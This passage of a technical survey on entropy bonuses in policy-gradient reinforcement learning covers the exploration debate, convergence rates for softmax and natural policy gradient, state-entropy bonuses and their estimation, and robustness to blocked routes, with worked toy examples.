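Bolland and colleagues regard as folklore the usual explanation of entropy bonuses, which is that they make the agent explore. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of this explanation, in which entropy keeps alternative actions in use long enough for the agent to discover better strategies. The slides for Bolland's thesis defence reject it most bluntly: "Entropy bonuses have no exploration role." In reinforcement learning theory, exploration means deliberately taking actions that are probably worse in order to learn about the environment. A policy-gradient algorithm makes no such decision, since it just performs gradient ascent on L.

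The gridworld experiment is the best evidence for this view. Ahmed and colleagues gave the learner exact gradients, so it had nothing left to discover, yet entropy still made runs succeed that would otherwise have failed. Exploration cannot explain that result. The form of the bonus also counts against exploration as the explanation, because an action bonus does not track what the agent has tried. An unlikely action gets the same bonus whether the agent has taken it a thousand times or never.

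In the corridor, the disagreement is largely about words. The bonus improves the gradient estimates because it leads the agent to tiles where it eventually finds a reward it had not seen before, which most people would call exploring. Bolland and colleagues describe the same event as a rise in the probability of improvement. They also define insufficient exploration precisely, but under another name. They call a policy locally optimal with probability Δ if it is the best possible policy when only the rewards from some set of states and actions count, and it spends at least a share Δ of its time in that set. An agent that hovers near the start of the corridor meets this definition for a large Δ, because it almost never reaches the part where it could do better.

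A further experiment in the 2024 version seems to favour the optimisation view. The hand-written penalty for stepping left, which does not reward randomness, was more efficient in the corridor than either entropy bonus. It was also attractive for every δ, because the penalty, the return and L all have their maximum at θ = 1. But the designer has to know that the target is on the right to write this penalty. Exploration matters when nobody knows that, and a bonus for variety may then be the best available guess. Bolland and colleagues similarly argue that if the reward could be anywhere, a policy that visits all states and actions evenly is the best choice for finding it.

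Other researchers treat exploration as a separate problem for policy gradients. *PC-PG* (2020) argues that when rewards are sparse and the policy does not cover the relevant states, the gradient itself often vanishes, so better estimates of it would not help. In the corridor, too, the exact gradient is tiny at θ = 0.3, and the bonus helps partly by giving L a slope where J has almost none. Changing the shape of the objective and improving the estimates are therefore not always separate effects. *PC-PG* uses a policy cover, a growing set of policies that together reach much of the environment. Unlike an entropy bonus, the cover depends on which states earlier policies have visited.

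*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* also treats exploration as necessary, but it doesn't use bonuses. If an agent has only one attempt, it should take the action it currently believes is best, but with several attempts it gains from trying different actions. The paper's objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best reward over several attempts, accounting for uncertainty about the rewards. Maximising this objective produces varied behaviour, and the number of attempts controls how varied it is.

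*SAGE* (2026), which deals with language models, agrees with Bolland that when a whole output counts as a single decision, an entropy bonus only flattens the distribution over outputs and does not direct the search towards any particular one. In problems with many steps, the bonus can direct the search, since soft values favour states with many acceptable actions, but that direction may be unrelated to what the agent still has to learn.

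### Similar benefits without a bonus

Some of these benefits can be obtained without a bonus. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) report that in earlier studies on MuJoCo, the physics simulator used for Hopper and HalfCheetah, entropy bonuses helped on some tasks and not on others. One possible reason is that a good starting point can make a bonus unnecessary.

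The toy problems show how this can happen. In the gridworld, three-quarters of the starting points led to a good policy without an entropy bonus. In the corridor, a learner that starts at θ = 0.7 finds the reward in more than 99% of its batches and doesn't need a bonus, while one that starts at 0.3 almost never finds it. PPO's limit on each update would not help the second learner, because most of its updates are zero. The limit could help a learner that starts with a random policy and would otherwise become nearly deterministic after a few lucky histories.

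## Proven convergence rates with and without action entropy

In experiments, action entropy helps some learners and not others. Theorems can separate its effects more cleanly, but only in problems simple enough to analyse. A convergence theorem consists of assumptions, a quantity to be bounded, the rate at which the bound shrinks, and constants. Typically, for a finite problem with exact gradients, the gap in return after t updates is at most C/t, where C is a constant.

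With a bonus, the bound is usually on the gap in L, which is how far the current policy falls short of the maximum of the learning objective. The optimality gap caused by the bonus is in addition to this. Under a bound of C/t, a gap ten times smaller takes ten times as many updates. Under a bound of Ce^(−ct), it takes only about 2.3/c more updates, however small the gap already is. Optimisation papers call this exponential rate "linear convergence". The constants matter as much as the rate, because a bound with an enormous C or a tiny c may guarantee nothing within a feasible training run.

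### Where the curvature comes from

The proof of the exponential rate for the bias describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends taking each action in each state, ν(s, a) = d(s)π(a|s), because the return is linear in these shares. The possible values of ν form a polytope, a region with flat faces, because the visits to each state must agree with the transition rule. The return is therefore highest at a corner of the polytope, or along a whole face if several policies tie.

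The action-entropy term is concave in ν. It is linear along changes that scale all the visits to a state but leave the action probabilities alone. But if every policy visits every state, two different points of the polytope always belong to different policies. The term is therefore strictly concave on the polytope, as Müller and Cayci explain, and L has a single maximiser. In these coordinates, neither J nor L has a local maximum that isn't global. J is linear and has a maximum at a corner of the polytope, while the bonus makes L curve around its maximum.

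Policy-gradient algorithms update the parameters θ rather than ν, and the softmax changes the shape of the objectives. Mei and colleagues show that even with a single state, neither objective is concave in θ. L still has a rounded maximum in θ, however. Near it, L is approximately quadratic, so the gap to the maximum grows with the square of the distance and the slope grows with the distance. The slope is therefore proportional to the square root of the gap. When a softmax policy approaches a corner without a bonus, the slope is proportional to the gap itself, which is much smaller than its square root when the gap is small.

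This difference determines the convergence rate. Small gradient steps raise the objective at a speed of ‖∇L‖², the square of the slope. If the slope is at least c times the gap, the gap shrinks at a speed of at least c² · gap², which bounds it by 1/(c²t). If the slope is at least c times the square root of the gap, the speed is at least c² · gap, and the bound decays exponentially.

### Softmax policy gradient

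Mei and colleagues turned this argument into theorems for tabular softmax policies with exact gradients, assuming episodes can start in any state. Without entropy, the gap in return shrinks like 1/t. They also proved a matching lower bound, so a better analysis could not improve this rate. With action entropy at a fixed weight, the gap in L shrinks exponentially, but the policy approaches the maximiser of L rather than the best policy for the task.

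In both cases the factor c depends on the policy. Without entropy it is proportional to the probability of the best action, so progress is slow when that probability is small. Mei and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem with one state and three actions, which earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the learner was close to the best policy after 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it first moved towards the second action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

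With entropy, c depends on the smallest probability of any action, including the bad ones. That probability has to become small if the final policy is to be good. With two actions that earn 1 and 0, the whole calculation fits on a line. Let x be the difference between their scores, p the probability of the good action, and training time the number of updates multiplied by a small step size. Then x changes at the rate

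2p(1 − p)(1 − λx).

The learner converges to x = 1/λ. Near that point, convergence is exponential at every weight λ, and the remaining distance falls by a factor of e every 1/(2λp(1 − p)) units of training time. This time grows rapidly as λ falls, from about 10 units at λ = 0.5 to 380 at λ = 0.2 and 110,000 at λ = 0.1.

By the same formula, the bonus speeds up progress on the task itself only while the good action is the less likely one. Once the good action is more likely, x is positive and the factor 1 − λx is below one, so the bonus slows the learner down. From a uniform start, bringing the loss of return down to 0.01 takes 54 units without entropy and about 85 with λ = 0.1. If the good action starts with a probability of 0.0001, x is about −9.2, and a weight of 0.5 makes the learner move 5.6 times as fast at first. Entropy is therefore most useful when the policy favours the wrong actions,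 as in the gridworld of Ahmed and colleagues.

The constants can be far worse in problems with many states. In *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) write out the exponent in the theorem of Mei and colleagues, which is proportional to (1 − γ)⁴, to the square of the smallest action probability that occurs during training, and, for small weights, to λ. They point out that existing theory does not rule out that this probability depends exponentially on the number of states, the discount factor or 1/λ. In the two-action example, it already depends exponentially on 1/λ for small weights.

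Without a bonus, extreme slowness is proven. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state on which plain softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive numbers. The learner has exact gradients, starts from a uniform policy and can begin an episode in any state. The problem contains a chain of states, and the time each of them takes to learn is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken two places earlier. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the next ones in this sequence take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The learner does reach the best policy in the end, but nobody could wait for it.

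### Natural policy gradient

Plain softmax policy gradient is slow because the gradient for an action's score is multiplied by the action's probability and by the share of time spent in the state. The natural policy gradient removes both factors. For a tabular softmax policy, it simply adds a multiple of the advantage to each score, so the score of a rare but good action rises as fast as that of a common one. With action entropy in the reward, the update becomes

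π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1 − ηλ/(1 − γ)) · exp( η Q_λ(s, a) / (1 − γ) ),

where Q_λ is the soft value of the action. The power, which is below one, flattens the old policy, and the exponential shifts probability towards actions with high soft value.

Cen and colleagues prove that with exact soft values and any step size η up to (1 − γ)/λ, the gap in L shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ηλ)^t, which is close to exp(−ληt) when ηλ is small. Their constants contain no hidden factors and barely depend on the number of states. For a uniform starting policy and rewards between 0 and 1, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives the bound after T updates as

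15(1 + λ log|A|)/(1 − γ) · (1 − ηλ)^(T−1).

To guarantee a gap of at most ε in the return itself, Cen and colleagues set λ = (1 − γ)ε/(4 log|A|), allowing half of ε for the effect of the bonus and half for unfinished optimisation. Because λ must shrink with ε, the number of updates at a fixed step size grows in proportion to 1/ε, with an extra logarithmic factor, so convergence is no longer exponential.

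The table shows this calculation for four actions and γ = 0.9, so returns lie between 0 and 10. For comparison, the last column uses the standard bound from the same tutorial for natural policy gradient without entropy, (log|A|/η + 1/(1 − γ)²)/T.

| Target gap in return | Weight λ | Updates with entropy, η = 1 | Updates with entropy, largest η | Updates without entropy, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
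| 1 | 0.018 | 320 | 56 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 4,400 | 78 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 | 57,000 | 99 | 10,000 |

At a step size of 1, the guarantee with entropy is worse than the one without it. At the largest permitted step size, the guarantee with entropy is far better, and the gap in L shrinks by a factor of γ per update whatever the weight. Little of this improvement comes from entropy. At that step size, the update discards the old policy and takes the softmax of Q_λ/λ, which for such small weights nearly always picks the action with the highest value. This is almost policy iteration, a classical method that switches to the highest-valued action in every state and whose error also shrinks by a factor of γ per update, without an entropy bonus.

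These are upper bounds, and Li and colleagues warn against ranking algorithms by upper bounds that may not be tight. The true rates, however, support the same conclusion. Müller and Cayci prove that natural policy gradient without entropy also converges exponentially in a finite problem. Apart from powers of k, its gap in return after k updates shrinks like exp(−Δηk), where Δ is again the smallest shortfall of a suboptimal action and η now absorbs the factor 1/(1 − γ). They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent. With η defined the same way, the gap in L with entropy shrinks like exp(−ληk).

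The comparison therefore depends on whether Δ or λ is larger. The bias from the bonus becomes exponentially small only when λ is well below Δ, and the method without entropy then eventually converges faster. In the two-action example, natural policy gradient raises x at a rate of 1 − λx. Its loss falls to 0.01 after 4.6 units of training time without entropy and after 6.2 with λ = 0.1.

A designer who knows the number of updates k in advance can set the weight λ to √(Δ/(ηk)). The bias, exp(−Δ/λ), and the optimisation error, exp(−ληk), then both equal exp(−√(Δηk)). Müller and Cayci prove an overall rate that is exponential in √k. This improves on the earlier guarantee of about log k/(ηk) for the regularised method but is still slower than exp(−Δηk).

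If Δ is tiny, exp(−Δηk) may stay close to 1 for an impractically long time. For any number of updates T, the gap is about as large as 1/T on a problem with Δ close to 1/(ηT), so no exponential guarantee without entropy can hold for all problems at once. According to the tutorial, increasing or adaptive step sizes also give exponential rates without a bonus.

### Speed in tabular problems, local optima in others

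For tabular softmax policies, gradient ascent on the return converges to the best policy without an entropy bonus, provided the step size is small enough and episodes can start in every state. This setting has no bad local optima for the bonus to remove, but the bonus can still make convergence faster.

The guarantee can fail if the starting distribution leaves out some states. In an example from Mei and colleagues, every state leads only to itself, so a learner that never starts in a given state gets a gradient of zero there and never improves its policy for that state. The entropy bonus does not help, because its gradient is multiplied by the same factor d(s), which is zero for that state.

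A restricted policy can have real local optima, like the two-parameter controller of the car in the valley. Such a policy can reach only a curved subset of the polytope, and a linear function can have several peaks on a curved subset. For example, suppose a problem has a single decision with three actions that earn 0.6, 0 and 1, and the policy has one parameter θ that gives them scores of −θ, 0 and θ. Raising θ moves probability from the first action towards the third, but while θ is negative it also makes the middle action more likely. When θ is below about −0.75, raising θ lowers the return, so gradient ascent pushes θ down without limit and the return approaches 0.6. A tabular policy would reach a return of 1 on the same problem.

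Here the bonus does give global optimality. At a weight of 0.1 the trap remains, but above about 0.158, L slopes upwards everywhere on the left and has a single maximum on the right. At a weight of 0.16, the policy at that maximum loses only 0.002 of the return. The trade-off is not guaranteed to be this favourable in general, and it was much worse in the valley example.

### Results beyond tabular policies

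Theorems for restricted policies have to exclude such traps by assumption. In *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) study log-linear policies, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features of the state and action, and allow states and actions to be continuous. They prove that the gap in L shrinks exponentially under exact gradient ascent in continuous time.

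Their main assumption, realisability, is that the features can express every policy's soft values exactly, up to a constant in each state. The three-action example violates this assumption because its rewards of 0.6, 0 and 1 do not lie on a straight line. If the middle action earned 0.8, the rewards would lie on a line, and the trap would disappear even without a bonus.

The tabular proof does not carry over to these policies. In the tabular case, each state has its own scores and the gradients in a state sum to zero over the actions, which helps keep every action's probability away from zero. This argument fails with shared weights because each parameter affects many states. Chen and colleagues choose features for which the KL penalty grows without limit as the weights grow. Gradient ascent never lowers L, so the weights stay in a bounded region, where the slope remains steep enough to guarantee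 convergence. Trigonometric features satisfy the condition, but the "hat" functions that engineers use to interpolate between grid points do not, so the theorem excludes some sensible features. The exponential rate depends on the starting point.

*Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives a weaker guarantee for the natural policy gradient without exact realisability. Under conditions on the features and on how well the data cover the states, the error falls exponentially, but only to a level determined by how poorly the features fit the values.

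### Sampled gradients

Exact gradients are the least realistic assumption so far. For the natural policy gradient, Cen and colleagues show that if every soft value estimate is within δ of the true value, the gap still shrinks exponentially until it reaches a floor proportional to δ.

Noise harms plain policy gradient more. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (Ding, Zhang and Lavaei, 2021) notes that the advantages of entropy under exact gradients may not hold when gradients are estimated from samples. One problem is that the bonus term −log π(a|s) has no upper limit, so a single rare action can produce a huge gradient estimate. The paper proves that the variance of the estimate is still bounded, because an action of probability p contributes about p(log p)² to it, which goes to zero as p does.

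A second difficulty is that L flattens when the scores become large, so a few noisy steps can carry the learner to a region with almost no gradient. Ding and colleagues therefore use large batches of histories at first and small ones near the maximum, where the curvature pulls the learner back. Their method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

That figure leaves out constants that depend on the weight and the problem. Labbi and colleagues give a bound for sampled gradients with every dependence explicit. To find a policy within ε of the best return, softmax with entropy needs a number of samples that grows like

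exp( |log π_min| / (ε(1 − γ)³ρ_min) ),

multiplied by further powers of the same quantities. Here π_min is the smallest probability under the reference policy and ρ_min is the smallest probability of starting in any state. With four equally likely actions, ten equally likely starting states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the exponent alone is about 140,000. This is an upper bound and may be very pessimistic, but Labbi and colleagues know of no polynomial guarantee for the combination of softmax and entropy.

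They obtain a polynomial bound by replacing both. Tsallis penalties have a parameter α and approach entropy as α approaches 1. For α between 0 and 1, the probability of a bad action falls only as a power of the weight, as with the logarithmic barrier. With the best choice of α, the number of samples grows like ε⁻¹², up to logarithmic factors, which is still enormous. With entropy, bad actions have almost no probability at small weights, so the bias vanishes quickly. This also makes learning slow, because an action with almost no probability produces almost no gradient.

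Labbi and colleagues also tried Tsallis policies and penalties in PPO, with 25 random seeds per setting. On a pole-balancing task with noisy rewards, values of α below 1 beat the standard version, and their advantage increased with the noise. On the largest versions of DeepSea, a grid in which only one sequence of actions reaches the reward, α = 0.7 did best, but no single value was best on both tasks.

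### Assumptions that fail for deep networks

PPO and similar algorithms are closely related to the natural policy gradient, but these theorems rely on several assumptions that may not hold when the policy is a neural network. The network shares its parameters across states, so an update that improves the policy in one state can make it worse in another. Nothing ensures that the network can represent the soft values of every policy reached during training. Its features also change as it learns, while the theorems for log-linear policies assume fixed features.

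Most tasks begin from a narrow set of starting states, which makes ρ_min zero or practically zero. The error bound of Cen and colleagues requires the critic to be accurate for every state and action, but a critic is usually accurate only in the states that the current policy visits. For problems with many states, the theorem of Mei and colleagues requires a very small step size of about (1 − γ)³/8, which is roughly 0.0000001 at γ = 0.99. The theorems for L also do not cover update-only methods such as A3C.

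## Rewarding the entropy of visited states

An agent can compute action entropy from its own action probabilities, but it has to estimate state entropy from runs of the policy. This extra work can be worthwhile because random actions may hardly spread the agent's visits across states.

### Random actions in a long corridor

For example, suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of 100 tiles and moves one tile left or right at each step, staying in place if it walks into a wall. A policy that picks left or right with equal probability has the highest possible action entropy, but its steps mostly cancel out. With γ = 0.99, each tile gets about 0.87 times the discounted visits of the tile to its left, so the agent spends less than 0.1% of its discounted time in the far half. The state-visitation entropy is 2.95, the same as if the agent divided its visits equally among 19 tiles.

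A policy that always goes right has zero action entropy, but its state entropy is 3.53, the same as if it visited 34 tiles equally often. It spends 37% of its discounted time on the last tile, so occasionally turning back from there would raise its state entropy further.

*Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization* (Islam, Ahmed and Precup, 2019) reports the same effect in gridworlds. In a grid with scattered walls, agents trained with only an action-entropy bonus stayed near the start, while agents that also received a state-entropy bonus spread much more widely. In a row of three rooms joined by small doors, only the agents with the state bonus reached the goal in the last room.

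### A reward that no policy can settle on

State entropy, H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s), is a concave function of the state-visitation distribution d, whereas an ordinary return is linear in d. This difference affects how an agent can maximise state entropy.

Suppose the agent's first action leads permanently to one of two rooms. If we ignore the starting state, the entropy is highest when the agent chooses each room half the time. No fixed reward can make this the only best policy, because under any fixed reward some deterministic policy does at least as well. At an even split, the bonus is 0.69 in both rooms, so every policy earns the same bonus. At a split of 90% to 10%, the bonus is 0.11 in the first room and 2.30 in the second. An agent that kept switching to the best policy for the latest bonus would keep alternating between the rooms.

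Averaging the action probabilities of two good policies does not reliably help either. Hazan and colleagues prove with a six-state example that state entropy is not concave in the policy. In one version, the agent first goes left, where it chooses between rooms A and B, or right, where it chooses between B and C. One policy goes left a third of the time and then always picks A. When it goes right, it picks B and C equally often. A second policy is its mirror image. Each policy visits the three rooms equally often, but averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that visits A and C 37.5% of the time each and B only 25%.

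If the agent instead picks one of the two policies at random before each run and follows it throughout, the visits remain even. The visitation distribution of such a mixture is the average of its members' distributions, so the concavity of entropy still applies.

### Building a mixture of policies

The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues relies on this fact. It starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps:

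1. Estimate the visitation distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Set the reward of each state to the slope of the entropy with respect to d(s), which is −log d(s) − 1.
3. Find a nearly optimal policy for this reward, treating it as fixed.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply the weights of the existing policies by 1 − η.

In the two-room problem with η = 0.1, suppose the first policy always chooses room A. The algorithm then adds policies that choose B until A's share falls below one half, which takes seven rounds. After that, the new policies alternate between A and B, but each gets so little weight that A's share stays between about 0.47 and 0.53.

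The method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which maximises a concave function by solving a series of linear problems. Because the objective is concave, giving the new policy a weight of η in the mixture closes at least a fraction η of the remaining gap to the maximum, apart from errors in steps 1 and 3 and an error of order η² from the objective's curvature. For a smooth objective, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the maximum grows roughly as 1/ε and does not depend on the number of states.

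Entropy is not smooth, because its slope becomes infinite as d(s) approaches zero. Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm, which brings the number of states back into the bound:

(400|S|/ε²) · log(10 log|S| / ε).

For 100 states and ε = 0.1, this is about 25 million rounds. If the transitions are unknown, the bound on the number of episodes includes a term that grows like |S|³/ε⁶, which is 10¹² in the same example before constants and logarithms. These are worst-case guarantees, and in experiments with a pendulum, a car on a hill and a four-legged robot, the agent spread its visits much more widely than a random policy did within a small number of rounds. The experiments used a related objective whose reward is proportional to 1/d(s), which favours rare states more strongly.

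A single policy can replace the final mixture. If it takes each action in a state as often as the mixture does, averaged over the mixture's discounted visits to that state, it has exactly the same visitation distribution. In a small problem the agent can tabulate this policy, but with neural networks it would have to train another network to imitate the mixture.

Hazan and colleagues had no task reward, but their argument also works with one. The return is linear in the visit frequencies, so adding a weighted state entropy gives a concave objective, and the planner in step 3 would use r(s, a) − λ log d(s) as its reward, up to a constant. Local optima are then not a problem for an unrestricted policy, but there is still an optimality gap, which is at most λ log|S|/(1 − γ) by the earlier linear bound.

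### The gradient and where its bias comes from

Most practical methods train one policy by gradient ascent instead of building a mixture. Differentiating the entropy gives two sums:

∇H(d) = −Σₛ ∇d(s) log d(s) − Σₛ d(s) ∇log d(s).

The second sum, the policy's effect on its own bonus, is zero, as explained earlier. The first sum is the gradient of an ordinary average reward, with the reward fixed at the current value of −log d(s). The policy-gradient theorem therefore gives

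∇H(d) = E[ ∇log π_θ(a|s) · Q(s, a) ],

where s comes from d, a comes from the policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of −log d from that step onward.

Dropping the second sum, as practical methods do, therefore costs nothing when d is exact. The bias that Bolland and colleagues attribute to this step comes instead from replacing d with an estimate d̂. The method then follows

−Σₛ ∇d(s) log d̂(s) = ∇H(d) + Σₛ ∇d(s) log( d(s)/d̂(s) ).

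If d̂ is wrong by the same factor in every state, the last sum is zero and the error does no harm. Otherwise, the gradient points in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent now chooses the two rooms equally often but still uses an estimate from when it chose the first room 90% of the time. The entropy is already at its maximum, but the outdated bonuses of 0.11 and 2.30 keep pushing the agent towards the second room.

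Islam and colleagues separated the effect of the bonus from this bias by computing the exact gradient on Frozen Lake, a standard gridworld small enough to allow it. State entropy gave stable results over a wide range of weights but led to a suboptimal policy. They expected this because the best policy for the task does not cover the grid evenly. Action entropy led to a better policy, but only with a decaying weight that was hard to tune. Using both bonuses gave the fastest learning.

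Some methods reward the entropy of visited state–action pairs. This equals the state entropy plus the average action entropy, so it combines both bonuses. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) gives a gradient for this entropy that counts the current step's bonus twice, so for a single decision it is twice the true gradient. The extra term is equivalent to an action-entropy bonus applied only in the update, and the paper's algorithm implements it that way, with a separate weight.

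They prefer state-action pairs to states because an agent can visit every state without trying every action. In their five-state example, one action moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. The policy with the highest state entropy always takes the same action in each state, so it collects no data on the alternatives.

### Estimating where the policy goes

The simplest estimate divides the states into cells and counts visits, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the four-legged robot, Hazan and colleagues reduced 29 state variables to seven and divided each into 15 or 16 intervals, which gives about 194 million cells. They estimated the visits in each round from 100,000 steps, so at least 99.9% of the cells were empty. Counts from so few steps can be used to detect that a region is new, but not to measure small probabilities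 accurately.

A learned density model can generalise between similar states. Zhang and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. They ended each run with probability 1 − γ at every step, so that the data followed the discounted distribution. Their model gives only a lower bound on a state's log-probability, so it tends to make the bonus too large, by an amount that can differ between states.

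The changing reward also means that a value estimate learned from last round's bonuses is out of date. Zhang and colleagues kept data from several recent rounds and recalculated all the rewards with the latest density model before training the value estimate.

Islam and colleagues used a substitute that takes less computation. Their policy network also produces a random code for each state, and they reward the entropy of that code. The network can raise this entropy by making the codes noisier, without sending the agent anywhere new. The researchers acknowledge that the codes may not reflect the true distribution of visited states. The wider coverage in their gridworlds suggests that the substitute can still work. It also sped up learning in mazes with sparse rewards, but improved SAC only slightly in continuous control.

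Nearest-neighbour methods need no density model. If the k-th nearest of n sampled states is at distance ρ in D dimensions, the density is roughly proportional to k/(nρᴰ), so the bonus is D log ρ plus a constant. The constant does not affect the gradient unless runs can end early, in which case it can create the same incentive to survive or to finish quickly as the action bonus does.

This method needs much more data as the number of dimensions, D, grows. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives an error that shrinks like n^(−1/D) with the number of sampled runs, n, compared with n^(−1/2) for the return or the action entropy. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs in two dimensions, but about a thousand times as many in ten.

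This is a strong reason to measure entropy over a few features, such as a robot's position. Judged by this rate alone, state entropy in two dimensions is no harder to estimate than the return. But the designer must know which features matter, since the bonus ignores variety in the others. If a maze has a locked door and the feature is the agent's position, picking up the key earns no bonus until the agent uses it to reach new positions.

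### Rewarding the variety of the future

All these methods estimate the current policy's state visits, so they generally need new runs whenever the policy changes. Bolland and colleagues avoid this in their off-policy paper by rewarding a different entropy. They define q(z|s, a) as the discounted distribution of features z that the agent will visit from the next step onward after taking action a in state s. The bonus is −KL(q‖q*), where the designer chooses the target distribution q*. With a uniform target, the bonus is the entropy of the future features minus a constant.

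The distribution of future states satisfies a recursion similar to the one for values:

q(s̄|s, a) = (1 − γ) p(s̄|s, a) + γ E[ q(s̄|s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's next action. Bolland and colleagues prove that repeated application of the right-hand side converges to the true distribution. An agent can therefore learn q from stored transitions, including those that older policies produced. In practice they leave out the correction for the difference between old and new policies, so the learned distribution depends partly on the old ones. They also found that learning became unstable when γ was close to one.

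Here, treating the bonus as a fixed reward introduces a bias, even if q is exact. Suppose the agent has only one action at its first step, and at the second step it chooses permanently between two rooms. The variety of its future states depends only on the choice of room, but the agent receives the bonus for that variety at the first step. A policy gradient credits an action only with the rewards that follow it. The choice of room therefore gets no credit for this bonus, and this part of the gradient is zero although the true gradient generally is not.

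Bolland and colleagues justify the new bonus with a lower bound on return. If rewards are never negative and a policy visits every future state–action pair at least a fraction c as often as the best policy does, its return is at least a fraction c of the best return. They then split the difference between the two policies' visitation distributions into each distribution's distance from the target q*. The agent can reduce its own policy's distance, while the best policy's distance is fixed by the task.

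The guarantee is weak. With 100 pairs and a uniform target, a policy that matches the target exactly is guaranteed only 1% of the best return, because the best policy may spend all its time on one pair. The split also makes the bound zero if the best policy never visits a pair that has positive probability under the target, as when the best policy is deterministic. Finally, the bound requires the policy to be close to the target at every pair, whereas entropy measures only an average. The argument supports varied behaviour as a starting point when the reward is unknown, but it does not bound the optimality gap of a policy trained on task reward and bonus together.

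In MiniGrid mazes, Bolland and colleagues compared the future-visit bonus with SAC and with a bonus for ordinary state entropy, using 15 runs each and the agent's position as the feature. When policies were trained on the bonuses alone, the ordinary state bonus gave the most even visits in most mazes, with the future-visit bonus close behind and SAC far below. But the policies trained with the future-visit bonus reached the goal considerably more often. Bolland and colleagues suggest that these policies visited more places within each run, while ordinary state entropy can be high because different runs go to different places.

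With the task reward included, the future-visit method did at least as well as SAC in every maze, and SAC mostly failed in the larger ones. The future-visit method was also slightly better than the ordinary state bonus in all but one maze. The two state bonuses have different scales and the weights were constant, so this small advantage may come from a difference in effective weight rather than from the kind of entropy.

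### Robustness to blocked routes

Differences between runs can be useful if conditions change after training. Action entropy mostly adds variation around one route, while state entropy can favour several routes to the same goal. Ashlag and colleagues investigate whether favouring several routes makes policies more robust.

They prove a counterpart of Eysenbach and Levine's theorem on action entropy. The return plus weighted state entropy equals, up to a constant, the policy's lowest return when an adversary with a limited budget changes the reward. The adversary's best strategy is to lower the reward most in the states the policy visits most, rather than for its most likely actions. With 100 states and a weight of λ, a state that takes up half of the agent's time loses 3.9λ more reward than one with an average share.

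As the weight approaches zero, the adversary can lower the reward of each state by at most the budget. As the weight grows, only the average reduction over all states is limited, so the adversary can concentrate the reduction in one state.

The guarantee for changes to the transitions is weaker. For positive rewards, Ashlag and colleagues derive a lower bound on the worst-case return that rises with state entropy. The bound covers changes that do not shift the policy's state visits too far. Adding action entropy loosens the bound, but they do not claim it is tight, and action entropy often helped in their experiments.

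They also prove that no entropy bonus can fully represent the worst case over a set of transition changes. If every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions cannot affect the return, so a correct penalty would have to be zero. An entropy bonus does not depend on the reward, so it cannot become zero only when the rewards are all equal.

Rewarding entropy also does not protect against bad luck. For any positive weight on the bonus, Ashlag and colleagues construct a problem in which it lowers the average return of the worst runs by an arbitrarily large amount. The bonus rewards a route that scatters the agent over many states, a few of them disastrous, just as it rewards one that visits many states safely.

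The experiments tested agents on changes they had not seen in training, with 25 random seeds. Each bonus had the largest weight that reduced the return on the original task by less than 5%. The agents with a state bonus also had some action entropy, to keep training stable. In an empty grid that later acquired a large wall, these agents reached the goal clearly more often than agents with action entropy alone or no bonus. They also did better when the goal moved. With small obstacles scattered evenly over the grid, action entropy alone was slightly better. In a simulated pushing task with a wall across the usual path, the state bonus again helped most, and its benefit levelled off as the weight grew.

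These gains depended on the number of runs per entropy estimate. With only four runs per estimate in the pushing task, the advantage over action entropy was no longer clear. The return on the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested only that task would not notice the loss of robustness.

Nearest-neighbour error is one likely cause, but Ashlag and colleagues describe another that would remain even with a perfect estimate from each run. If an agent in a grid of two rows and six columns computes the entropy from a single run, the best way to raise it is to follow one long, fixed path through as many cells as possible before reaching the goal. This policy visits many states within a run but has no alternative route if something blocks its path. Robustness to such a blockage requires variety between runs.

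### Spreading out without learning

The three-state example of Viteri and colleagues, introduced earlier, is small enough to work out exactly. The agent starts in one state, and the other two are final states that it can never leave. It is in one of two possible worlds and does not know which. The action TEST leads to the first final state in one world and to the second in the other, so the agent immediately learns which world it is in. RANDOM leads to each final state with probability one half in both worlds, so its outcome gives the agent no information about the world.

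If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, it spends a share 1 − γ of its discounted time at the start. The shares of the two final states are γ(1 + p)/2 and γ(1 − p)/2, in an order that depends on the world. With h(x) for the entropy of a choice with probabilities x and 1 − x, the state entropy in either world is

h(γ) + γ h( (1 + p)/2 ).

This entropy is highest at p = 0 for every positive discount factor. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.95 if the agent always chooses RANDOM and 0.33 if it always chooses TEST. An agent that maximises state entropy therefore always chooses RANDOM and can only guess which world it is in. The future-visit bonus also favours RANDOM, because that choice makes the agent's next state as uncertain as possible.

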